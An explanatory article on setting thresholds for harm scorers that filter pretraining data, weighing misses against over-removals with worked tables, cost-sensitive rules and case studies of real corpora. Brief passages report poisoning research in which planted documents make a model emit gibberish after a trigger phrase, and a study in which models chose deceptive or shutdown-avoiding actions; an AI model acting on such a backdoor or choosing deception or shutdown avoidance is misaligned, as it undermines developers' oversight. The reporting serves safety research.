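# Estimating what each type of harm-scorer error costs when setting filter thresholds

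## What are the two errors of a harm scorer, and why is counting them not enough?

In pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, developers repeatedly adjust the model so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text called the corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which later stages of training turn into an assistant. A base model picks up whatever the corpus contains, and a corpus taken from the web contains insults, fraud schemes and, occasionally, instructions for making a weapon.

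Knowledge from pretraining is hard to remove afterwards, so some developers filter the corpus first. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the documents that scored above a cut-off, and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. The program that assigns the scores is a harm scorer. The cut-off is the threshold, and filtering removes any document that scores at or above it.

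Harm filters come in several kinds. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering strategies into eight types, including word lists, blacklists of web addresses and classifiers for toxic language. A word list flags any text that contains a listed term. A classifier is a model trained on examples labeled harmful or harmless, and it returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely a new document is to belong with the harmful examples. A developer can also give a large language model a written definition of harm and have it grade each document, but this is expensive for a whole corpus. Chen and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this, judged it too costly and used a much smaller model.

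A filter can also run a method that takes little compute first, then use a more compute-intensive one on the documents that remain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a word list and then a classifier to remove text related to biological threats from pretraining data. Documents with no more than two listed terms, 91.58 percent of the total, were let through without going to the classifier. A harmful document among them never receives a classifier score, so no classifier threshold can catch it.

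Some classifiers score harm in levels rather than on a scale from 0 to 1. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used one with six levels, from 0 for safe to 5 for very harmful. They treated text at level 3 or above as harmful, 5.5 percent of the total, and kept one of their models from learning from any of it. Moving the threshold to 2 or 4 would have changed the training data without changing the classifier.

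### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a corpus has 10 million documents, and a scorer has given each one a number from 0 to 1. Careful readers have then established what share of the documents in each score band (an interval of scores) is really harmful. A judgment like theirs is called an adjudicated label. It is slower and more expensive than a scorer's, and people treat it as the truth when they check a scorer.

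| Score band | Documents | Share harmful | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30,000 | 50% | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 300,000 | 1% | 3,000 | 297,000 |
| below 0.1 | 9,500,000 | 0.01% | 950 | 9,499,050 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 0.52% | 51,950 | 9,948,050 |

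The base rate is the share of harmful documents in the whole corpus, here 0.52 percent. The scorer in the example ranks documents sensibly, since higher score bands contain a larger share of harmful documents, but its scores are not probabilities. A calibrated score would equal the share of harmful documents among those that receive it, yet only half of the documents scored between 0.7 and 0.9 are harmful.

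Now set the threshold at 0.5. Every document falls into one of four cells.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Removed (score 0.5 or more) | 43,000 caught | 57,000 over-removals |
| Kept (score below 0.5) | 8,950 misses | 9,891,050 rightly kept |

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful document that scores below the threshold and stays in the training data. An over-removal, or false positive, is a harmless document that the filter removes because it scores at or above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of all harmful documents that the filter leaves in, here 8,950 out of 51,950, or 17.2 percent. Recall is the share of harmful documents that it removes, here 82.8 percent. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful, here 43,000 out of 100,000, or 43 percent.

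That precision is low even though the scorer wrongly removes only 57,000 of 9.9 million harmless documents, about 0.6 percent. Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by almost two hundred to one, so a small error rate on harmless documents produces more removals than a high success rate on harmful ones. The low base rate of harmful documents also makes overall accuracy nearly useless as a measure, because a filter that removed nothing would classify 99.48 percent of this corpus correctly.

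As the threshold falls, misses turn into catches and over-removals pile up.

| Threshold | Removed | Misses | Over-removals | Miss rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20,000 | 33,950 | 2,000 | 65.4% | 90.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 50,000 | 18,950 | 17,000 | 36.5% | 66.0% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 8,950 | 57,000 | 17.2% | 43.0% | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 200,000 | 3,950 | 152,000 | 7.6% | 24.0% | 0.38 |
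| 0.1 | 500,000 | 950 | 449,000 | 1.8% | 10.2% | 0.18 |

Each step down in the threshold removes more harmless documents per harmful one caught than the step before. The ratio is one to one for the step from 0.9 to 0.7, four to one for the step to 0.5, nineteen to one for the step to 0.3, and ninety-nine to one for the step to 0.1. These ratios describe only the marginal documents, those whose treatment changes when the threshold moves, and they can differ greatly from the average over everything removed. At a threshold of 0.3, 24 percent of all removed documents are harmful (the precision), but only 5 percent of those in the band just above the threshold are.

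The last column is a common way to fold both errors into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out to

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + misses + over-removals).

Among the five thresholds, F1 is highest at 0.7. But F1 uses only counts, so it would be highest at 0.7 whether the harmful documents were rude jokes or recipes for nerve gas. The total number of errors also ignores severity. A threshold of 0.9 produces 33,950 misses and 2,000 over-removals, while 0.7 produces 18,950 misses and 17,000 over-removals, and both sum to 35,950. Anyone who prefers one of the two is judging, explicitly or not, how bad a miss is compared with an over-removal.

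### From counts to downstream costs

A harm scorer's errors matter because they change the trained model's behavior or capability. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) explains that false negatives leave documents from the unwanted domain available for ordinary training, while false positives remove text that might have been useful. It also points out that even a refined filter only estimates which data teach the unwanted material, so it remains a proxy for what the finished model will know. Counting errors treats all false negatives as equally damaging and all false positives as equally damaging, and there are good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

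Take two misses from the 0.3 to 0.5 band. One is an abusive forum post much like thousands of others that the filter also failed to catch. The other is a clear and complete set of instructions that appears nowhere else in the corpus. Each adds one to the count, and losing the forum post would probably change nothing. The scores do not separate them either, because a typical classifier's number reflects how likely a document is to be harmful, with no regard to how much damage it would do. (A graded scale like the one Minder and colleagues used at least tries to capture severity.)

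The effect of missed documents also need not be proportional to their number or their share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 250 of them worked at every model size tested and planting 100 did not, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. Ordinary harmful documents are not designed to produce a specific behavior, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to them, but the result shows that a miss rate of a small fraction of a percent does not guarantee a small effect.

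The damage done by over-removals varies just as much. A model can learn everything in the thousandth report of a football match from the other 999, but it can't replace the only good description of a rare disease. Developers also often replace the text that a filter removes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) replaced the documents their filter flagged with repeats from the remaining text, so that the filtered model trained on as many words as the unfiltered one. In such a setup, the damage from an over-removal is the difference in value between the removed document and its replacement.

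The losses can also be greater for some groups than for others. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied a widely used list of sexual terms to web text and found that it removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. A total count of over-removals would not show that difference.

Some researchers have begun to ask about consequences at the labeling stage. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 500 sentences from the web, decided whether to remove each one, and could note what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. A toxicity classifier had flagged a sentence explaining how people scrape a wart to examine it, and an annotator objected that removing it would deprive people with the condition of health information. An advertisement for cannabis sweets passed all four filters under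 study, but an annotator thought it might invite people to take drugs.

The annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. This is not a reliable estimate of the filters' error rate on the web at large, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the two annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The harms the annotators wrote down are also predictions, since nobody trained a model with and without the wart sentence to test them.

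### Harmless text that teaches something harmful

The two-by-two table has a further weakness, because documents it counts as rightly kept may still do harm. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained classifiers to recognize medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They say explicitly that this label is a proxy. They want to remove text that improves the model's medical ability, but some text does so without containing any medical knowledge, and some medical text hardly matters. They give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI trained on English documents. A few of those documents contained scraps of French, and the model picked up basic French from them. A filter that sorted whole documents by language would have correctly marked them as English and let them in. Rathi and Radford found that the proxy was good enough for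 filtering to work well in their experiments, so the gap between a document's label and its influence on the model need not defeat a filter. The gap should still be measured, and in the experiments of Chen and colleagues the scorer's accuracy on labeled documents failed to predict what filtering did to the model.

Text about AI is a less obvious example. Tice and colleagues used a word list to remove most discussion of AI systems, from science fiction to technical papers on AI safety. Most of this text is presumably innocuous by any ordinary standard, and few harm scorers would flag it. They then gave their models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. On the main set of questions, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared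 with 31 percent for the model trained on filtered text. Because the filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data all at once, we can't tell from this result which documents were responsible.

A model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait that the output never mentions, an effect known as subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for a given animal passed on even through faithful paraphrases. For dolphins, the preference increased by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Inspecting the content would not have flagged such text. It is unclear how much this matters for pretraining, because the evidence so far mostly concerns pairs of copies of the same model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning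 method that trains a small set of added weights.

### Costs in behavior and costs in capability

A scorer's errors can affect a model's capabilities or its behavior, and these need different tests. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as answer a question about pathogens or write a working program, while behavior is what it tends to do when it has a choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a conference of scientists and officials, makes the same distinction when it recommends assessing both a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them. Chen and colleagues tested capabilities, using separate sets of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and on harmless ones such as ordinary chemistry, biology and mathematics. Tice and colleagues used scenarios to test behavior.

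Either error can affect what a model can do or how it behaves. A missed weapons manual may add to a model's capabilities without changing how it behaves, while a missed collection of abuse may do the reverse. Wrongly removing a chemistry textbook reduces capability. Some misses may do a little good. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which models that had seen less toxic text in pretraining produced less of it but were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests.

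The effects of the two errors are also measured in different units. A developer might learn that moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the rate of harmful answers by two percentage points and the score on a biology exam by one. Whether the move is worth making depends on how much biology knowledge the developer would give up for safer answers, which those two numbers don't measure.

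## How have developers chosen their thresholds?

Some developers choose a threshold based on how much text they are willing to lose, and others based on how much harmful text they are willing to keep. Only one of the accounts below compares thresholds by training models and testing them for both harmful and harmless capabilities. It describes a laboratory experiment, and no released model is known to use its threshold.

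Thresholds cannot be compared across projects because each classifier distributes its scores differently. A threshold of 0.4 on one scorer may remove more or less text than 0.9 on another. The share of text a filter removes is a better guide to how strict it is.

### Keeping enough text

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe an open English corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining research. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To find toxic text, they trained two classifiers on a public collection of labeled comments, one for hate and one for "NSFW" ("not safe for work") material. They scored sentences rather than documents, so the filter removed offending sentences and kept the rest of the page.

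Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1. Soldaini and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.0004, to catch anything even slightly toxic, and one of 0.4, to limit how much text they would lose. The lower threshold removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent of the text and the higher one 5.5 to 7.3 percent. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on each filtered version for 150 billion tokens. The lower threshold generally gave better results on tests of capability, but they adopted the higher one.

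The developers chose the less strict toxicity filter to keep the corpus large enough. They wanted two to three trillion tokens. To save storage and computing, they had downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as they expected to need, assuming that cleaning would shrink it at least tenfold. To their surprise, the filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates hardly overlapped in what they removed, so the losses added up. With the stricter toxicity filter, the corpus would have fallen short of its minimum size. For future versions, they planned to download more and filter more strictly.

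Developers who set a threshold to meet a token budget treat over-removal as the worse error and measure it by volume, so losing a sentence from a chemistry lesson counts the same as losing a sentence of spam. The web had plenty of text left, since Dolma used only 25 of the 97 Common Crawl snapshots that existed by February 2024. In practice, the cost of the stricter threshold was the expense of fetching and cleaning more pages.

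The training runs did not measure how a smaller corpus would affect a model that needs all of it, because each model stopped after 150 billion tokens and either threshold left enough text for that. Developers usually filter toxic text to make toxic output less likely, as Soldaini and colleagues note, but the runs did not measure toxic output. Their eight test sets cover abilities such as answering science questions and choosing a sensible continuation of a story, so a missed insult counted against a threshold only if it lowered one of those scores.

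The stricter filter gave better results even though much of the extra text it removed was presumably harmless. That text, roughly a quarter of the total, fell between the two thresholds and scored below 0.4. The classifiers may have raised scores for poor writing as well as for toxicity, but the experiment did not separate the two.

By contrast, average accuracy fell when Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, grouped web documents by toxicity and used the groups to decide how often a 2-billion-parameter model would see each document. It dropped from 56.81 percent to 54.99 or 53.62 percent, depending on how they formed the groups. They changed how documents were sampled rather than filtering them out, so the result does not directly contradict Dolma. They found that their classifier often marked news about subjects such as war and protest as toxic, even though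 such news is often well written, which is a plausible cause of the drop. Whether stricter filtering helps or hurts capability seems to depend on what else a scorer flags along with harmful text.

### Removing a fixed share

Apertus is a pair of openly documented models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from a group of mostly Swiss institutions. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, scored web documents in nine languages for toxicity and removed the highest-scoring 5 percent in each language. They chose the share of text to remove, and that share determined the threshold score for each language.

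The rule is useful when a project covers several languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples. Toxic documents are much rarer on the web, so the scores probably run too high, and by different amounts in different languages. A single threshold of 0.8 might remove a third of the Polish text and almost none of the Dutch because of differences between the classifiers, not the text. Removing 5 percent from each language prevents this.

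But removing a fixed share of documents doesn't account for how much of the text is harmful. In the invented corpus of 10 million documents, removing 5 percent means setting the threshold at 0.1, where about nine in ten removals are harmless. If 10 percent of the documents in a language were toxic, removing 5 percent would leave half of the toxic ones in even with a perfect scorer. The balance between misses and over-removals therefore varies between languages without anyone choosing it.

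Hernández-Cano and colleagues give no reason for choosing 5 percent rather than 2 or 10, and no measurement of what is lost by applying the rule. They could probably have measured this, since they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different mixtures to decide which quality-filtered datasets to use, and the same kind of experiment could have compared toxicity cut-offs.

They also deliberately exempted a good deal of text from the toxicity filter. One exemption covers code, mathematics and two English datasets that other developers had already selected for educational value, on the grounds that such text is clean enough. One of those datasets supplied the English web text for the first stage of training, so they did not run the toxicity classifier on any English text in that stage. The exemption rests on the assumption that a quality filter also removes most harmful text. Dolma's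 results give some reason to doubt this, because its quality and toxicity filters removed mostly different text. But Dolma's quality filter consisted of simple rules about things like punctuation, and a classifier for educational value may well exclude more abuse.

The other exemption covers languages with little available text. Apertus trained on text in 1,811 languages, but its developers did not filter for quality or toxicity outside the twenty with the most text, because the supply falls off so quickly. This is similar to Dolma's token budget, but applied to each language separately. Where text was scarce, they judged any over-removal too great a loss and accepted every miss.

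### Setting the cut-offs by judgment

For most languages, the training examples for the Apertus toxicity classifiers came from PleIAs, a company in Paris. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, PleIAs researchers Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate passages from 0 to 3 on five scales, four for bias (by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability) and one for violence and abuse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted a passage as toxic if its ratings totaled more than 0.

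Arnett and colleagues set a much higher threshold than Apertus did. They left a passage alone if its ratings totaled 3 or less and no single rating exceeded 2. A total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 with nothing else, counted as mild toxicity, and only a total of 7 or more counted as toxic. A passage with a total of 2 was acceptable to Arnett and colleagues, who commissioned the ratings, but Apertus used it as a positive example of toxicity. Because Apertus removes a fixed 5 percent, its low threshold does not increase the amount removed, but it can change which documents rank highest. The language model that produced the ratings was also very sensitive to any description of violent events, so some of the examples of toxicity may just be old reports of battles and crimes.

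PleIAs deliberately set high cut-offs. Its corpus consisted largely of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books and newspapers, which are in limited supply and full of views that readers now find offensive. Arnett and colleagues write that over-correction is almost as detrimental to their work as under-correction. This comes close to stating a cost ratio of under-correction to over-correction, a little above one, which hardly any developer does. The ratio rests on judgment, since they did not train models with different cut-offs to check it. They also had little evidence about the scorer's error rates, because they compared the language model's ratings with human ones on only 15 passages.

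In Arnett and colleagues' pipeline, a mistaken flag does less damage than in a filter that deletes text. Mildly toxic passages stay in the corpus with a written warning, and toxic ones go to a large language model for rewriting. If that model classifies a passage as harmless, it returns the text unchanged. A false positive therefore mostly wastes computing time, and the threshold determines how much. The classifier they trained on the ratings took 5 minutes to process 100,000 passages, whereas the large model took 205 minutes just to rate that many.

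### Catching as much harmful text as possible

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, took the opposite view of the two errors. They wanted to remove as much unsafe content as possible from the raw training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and they say they put recall first. (*Deep Ignorance* also leaned towards over-filtering.) They scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) with two scorers: a language model that worked from a written description of the levels, and a smaller classifier trained on labeled examples. Each document received the higher of its two scores.

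With this rule, a harmful document escapes only if both scorers miss it, while a harmless one is flagged if either scorer wrongly flags it. If each scorer misses 20 percent of harmful documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4 percent of the harmful documents and flag 9.75 percent of the harmless ones. In practice, two scorers tend to make mistakes on the same documents, so misses would fall by less and false flags would rise by less.

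The preference for recall also affected an earlier step, the training of the classifiers. Because nearly all web documents are safe, Maini and colleagues gave unsafe examples extra weight. For the larger classifiers they tried, a mistake on an unsafe example counted 100 times as much as a mistake on a safe one. They chose such weights for the recall they produced, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more a miss damages the finished model than a false positive does.

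When they tested the classifiers, they also cut long documents into chunks and kept the highest chunk score. This gives a long document more chances than a short one to exceed the filter's threshold, so a book-length history with one grim page could score as high as a short threat.

The result was a stricter filter that overstated the danger of text the reference labels rated as safe. Some of the language models that Maini and colleagues tested were far worse about this. One gave an article about motorized sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure, because the writer had jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends radiation at people. Another gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for illegal activity. They picked a more reliable model for the final scorer but accepted some mistakes of this kind in exchange for higher recall.

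They could do this because they reworked flagged documents instead of deleting them. They had a language model rewrite text with scores from 1 to 3 as explanations suitable for a classroom, and they turned the worst text, at 4 and 5, into moral lessons and examples of refusing a request. A harmless document flagged by mistake would lose its original wording but could keep much of its information. A developer who deletes everything above the threshold would lose much more information from harmless documents with the same scorer.

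The experiments don't show whether favoring recall helped, because the developers did not compare using the higher of the two scores with using the lower one or either scorer alone. They did train models on several mixtures of data, and a model trained only on text with a score of 0 was easier to talk into harmful answers than one trained on unfiltered text.

### Comparing trained models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered weapons information out of pretraining data, and compared several thresholds by pretraining a model at each. They tested the models on hazardous questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test about weapons of mass destruction. They also tested them on chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous material, and on general knowledge, mathematics, prose and computer code.

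At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. Since each question has four options, a model that guesses gets 25 percent right. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the advantage over guessing survived:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

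Filtering thus removed 33 percent of the model's advantage over chance. That advantage was small before filtering, so the percentage is somewhat uncertain. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are independent standard errors, the 33 percent has a standard error of 5 to 6 points.

In effect, they looked for a threshold that reduced hazardous knowledge without a detectable loss elsewhere. This rule avoids having to decide how much loss elsewhere is acceptable for a given reduction in hazardous knowledge, but it depends heavily on precise tests. If a test is too noisy to reveal a small loss, a strict threshold will look harmless. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering appeared to hurt at some thresholds and help at others. Using the same tests to pick a threshold and to report its performance can also overstate how well it works.

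The experiment did not measure the effect of losing training text, the factor that decided Dolma's threshold. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. They also do not report the share of documents removed at the 0.939 threshold. Without that figure, nobody can work out how many harmless documents the filter removed or what the average one was worth.

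The developers had no documents with known labels for ranking their classifiers, so they used language models to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version of it trained only to be helpful answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. On this test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm was the most accurate classifier, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples came second with 0.94. F1 can also be used to pick a threshold.

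Chen and colleagues ran the small classifier over the whole corpus, and this alone reduced the trained models' hazardous knowledge. When they added the more accurate classifier as a second step, the resulting models unexpectedly did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Using a list of dangerous names and terms to flag documents in parallel with the small classifier brought no consistent improvement.

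Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. Real web pages may differ too much from the tidy answers in the test set, which would make the F1 scores a poor guide to how the classifiers perform on an actual corpus. Or harm may be too subtle to define in writing, so a model learns it better from examples. They read a sample of flagged documents and found the kind of information they wanted to remove, but this check could not show what the filter missed. If they had relied on F1 alone, they would have added the extra step and ended up with a filter that did not work.

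The experiment shows that comparing trained models is feasible, at least for models the authors call medium-sized. It does not reveal which threshold, if any, Anthropic uses for the models it sells.

### What open model reports disclose

Developers often reuse a filter that someone else made. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a small German-first model for phones, whose developers excluded every website on UT1, a public blacklist that covers categories such as adult content, malware, phishing and fake news. They also removed profane text with rules and word lists. According to Arnett and colleagues, FineWeb, a large web dataset that many projects build on, also excludes blacklisted addresses. Apertus drew on FineWeb, so a blacklist had already filtered that data before the Apertus developers applied their own toxicity classifier.

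A blacklist of sites has no threshold for a developer to adjust. It removes every page on a listed site, including harmless ones, and keeps all pages from other sites. Word lists can be just as crude. The builders of C4, an early web corpus, removed any document containing a word from a list of obscenities, which amounts to a threshold of one word. Arnett and colleagues found that one common entry on such lists always referred to a female dog or another animal in a dataset of historical newspapers. They also cite evidence that blocking pornographic content reduces the amount of LGBTQ+ text and of text in African American English. A project that adopts a ready-made list also inherits these mistaken removals, usually without knowing how many there are.

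Later OLMo models also moved away from Dolma's toxicity threshold for web pages. OLMo 2 still used academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedias from Dolma, but its web pages came from another dataset, which kept the top 10 percent of pages by a quality score (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the steps that turned 252.6 billion raw web documents into a training pool for the next generation. The step aimed most directly at harmful content is an expanded blocklist of addresses for spam and adult material. A classifier later sorts the remaining pages into 24 topics, including adult content, so that the developers can adjust how much of each topic goes into training.

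By then, the shortage that had determined Dolma's threshold was gone. The web pool for Olmo 3 held 8.14 trillion tokens, and the final mix contained 4.51 trillion tokens of web text. Plenty of other text could have replaced whatever a stricter harm filter removed, so the case for a loose threshold would have to rest on what models learn from the removed documents. The tests that guided decisions about the data could measure only part of this, since they focus on science, medical knowledge, mathematics and code.

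Some developers run careful experiments on quality thresholds. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) used a quality classifier to score the web text for their French and English models. The classifier uses six criteria, including factual accuracy, grammar and general usefulness, but not harm. Before choosing to keep the top 10 percent of English documents, they compared four models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens from a different selection. Chen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for harm, but *GAPERON*'s comparison tested only capability.

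For many other models there is nothing to compare. Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that developers who release a model's weights without its data often reveal little about the data beyond the number of tokens. Soldaini and colleagues made a similar complaint about commercial models a year earlier. These developers may still have filtered out harmful text, but outsiders cannot tell which error they were more worried about, or whether anyone measured what it cost.

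| Corpus or model | Scorer | Threshold | Share removed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues | Two classifiers, for hate and NSFW text | 0.4 | 5.5 to 7.3% | Keep enough tokens |
| Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues | One toxicity classifier per language | Top 5% of scores in each language | 5% of documents in nine languages, with exemptions | None given with the rule |
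| Common Corpus, Arnett and colleagues | Classifier with five ratings from 0 to 3 | Total of 7 for "toxic" | None; warnings or rewriting instead | Over-correction is almost as bad as under-correction |
| SafeLM, Maini and colleagues | Higher of two scores from 0 to 5 | 1 for rewriting, 4 for refusals and moral lessons | No single figure; flagged text reused | Miss as little unsafe text as possible |
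| Experimental models, Chen and colleagues | Small fine-tuned classifier | 0.939 | Not published | Less hazardous knowledge, no significant loss elsewhere |
| Olmo 3, *Olmo 3* | Blocklist of web addresses | None; listed sites go | 84.6%, together with filters for language, length and repetition | Remove spam and adult content |

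## If both costs were known, where would the threshold go?

If a developer knew the cost of a miss, C_FN, and the cost of an over-removal, C_FP, in the same unit, they could set the threshold by comparing, for each document, the average cost of keeping it with the average cost of removing it. Elkan (2001) gave the classic statement of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

### Deriving the rule

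Let p be the probability that a particular document is harmful. If the developer keeps it, there is a probability p of a miss, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. If the developer removes it, there is a probability 1 − p of an over-removal, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Removing it is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the developer should remove the document when

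p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If R is the cost ratio C_FN ÷ C_FP, the right-hand side becomes 1 ÷ (1 + R). Doubling both costs doesn't move the cut-off, because only their ratio matters. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is a 50 percent probability of harm. If missing a harmful document is ten times as bad as removing a harmless one, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1 percent, and the filter will remove documents that are 90 percent likely to be harmless. Elkan points out that a bank can likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

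Both costs should be measured from the same baseline. Elkan shows how easily this goes wrong using a public dataset on bank loans, whose cost table assigns a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash is the same and the two entries should be equal. For filtering, a natural baseline is the model trained without the document. C_FN is then how much worse the model gets when a harmful document is added to the training data, and C_FP is how much better it gets when a harmless one is added. A page of abuse may also teach the model some grammar, and that benefit should be subtracted from C_FN.

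In the invented corpus of 10 million documents, p is the share of harmful documents in each score band. At a cost ratio of 10, the filter should remove every band in which more than 9.1 percent of documents are harmful, so the threshold is 0.5. A ratio of 50 lowers the cut-off to 2.0 percent and the threshold to 0.3. A ratio of 200 lowers the cut-off to 0.5 percent and the threshold to 0.1. Adding up the costs, with one over-removal as the unit, gives the same thresholds.

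| Threshold | Misses | Over-removals | Total cost, ratio 10 | Total cost, ratio 50 | Total cost, ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 51,950 | 0 | 519,500 | 2,597,500 | 10,390,000 |
| 0.9 | 33,950 | 2,000 | 341,500 | 1,699,500 | 6,792,000 |
| 0.7 | 18,950 | 17,000 | 206,500 | 964,500 | 3,807,000 |
| 0.5 | 8,950 | 57,000 | 146,500 | 504,500 | 1,847,000 |
| 0.3 | 3,950 | 152,000 | 191,500 | 349,500 | 942,000 |
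| 0.1 | 950 | 449,000 | 458,500 | 496,500 | 639,000 |

The developer does not need a precise cost ratio here. Any ratio between 19 and 99 leads to a threshold of 0.3, because the band just above 0.3 has 19 harmless documents for each harmful one and the band just below has 99. But a developer who assumed a ratio of 10 when the true ratio was 50 would choose a threshold of 0.5, and the total cost of errors would be 44 percent higher than at 0.3.

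Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends dividing a system's expected cost by the cost of the best policy that ignores the scores. At a cost ratio of 10, that policy is not to filter, and filtering at a threshold of 0.5 costs 28 percent as much. A result above 1 means the filter is worse than ignoring the scores. In the invented corpus, this happens at a threshold of 0.1 whenever the cost ratio is below about 8.8, because at that threshold the filter removes 449,000 harmless documents to catch 51,000 harmful ones.

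### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule applies to probabilities, and a raw score usually isn't one. If a developer with a cost ratio of 10 used 0.091 as the raw-score threshold, the filter would remove more than 500,000 documents from the invented corpus, about nine in ten of them harmless. The correct score threshold, 0.5, would remove 100,000.

Real scorers can be much further off, because developers often train them on a far higher proportion of harmful text than the corpus contains. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples, and Rathi and Radford trained their medical classifiers on equal numbers of medical and non-medical tokens. Balancing gives the classifier plenty of examples of the rare class, but its scores are then, at best, probabilities for a corpus in which half of the text is harmful.

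Bayes' theorem supplies a correction. Let s be the score, b the share of harmful examples in the scorer's training set, and b′ the share in the corpus. Then

p = s × (b′ ÷ b) ÷ [s × (b′ ÷ b) + (1 − s) × (1 − b′) ÷ (1 − b)].

In words, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains it, the developer multiplies the probability of each class by its new share over its old share, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For a balanced training set, b is 0.5 and the formula shortens to

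p = s × b′ ÷ [s × b′ + (1 − s) × (1 − b′)].

If 0.5 percent of the corpus is harmful, a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of harm of 0.0045 ÷ (0.0045 + 0.0995), or 4.3 percent. A document that looks very likely to be harmful is therefore about 96 percent likely to be harmless.

On such a scorer, cost ratios of 10, 50 and 200 put the threshold at about 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50. The scorer in the invented corpus overstates harm much less, so the same ratios led to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 there. On a balanced scorer at this base rate, a threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss is about 200 times as bad as an over-removal, so it is not a neutral default.

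The correction is exact only if the training set and the corpus differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless text. The harmful documents in one must resemble those in the other, and so must the harmless ones. This condition often fails. For example, about three quarters of the documents Rathi and Radford used to train their classifiers were academic papers and books, while the text they filtered came from the web.

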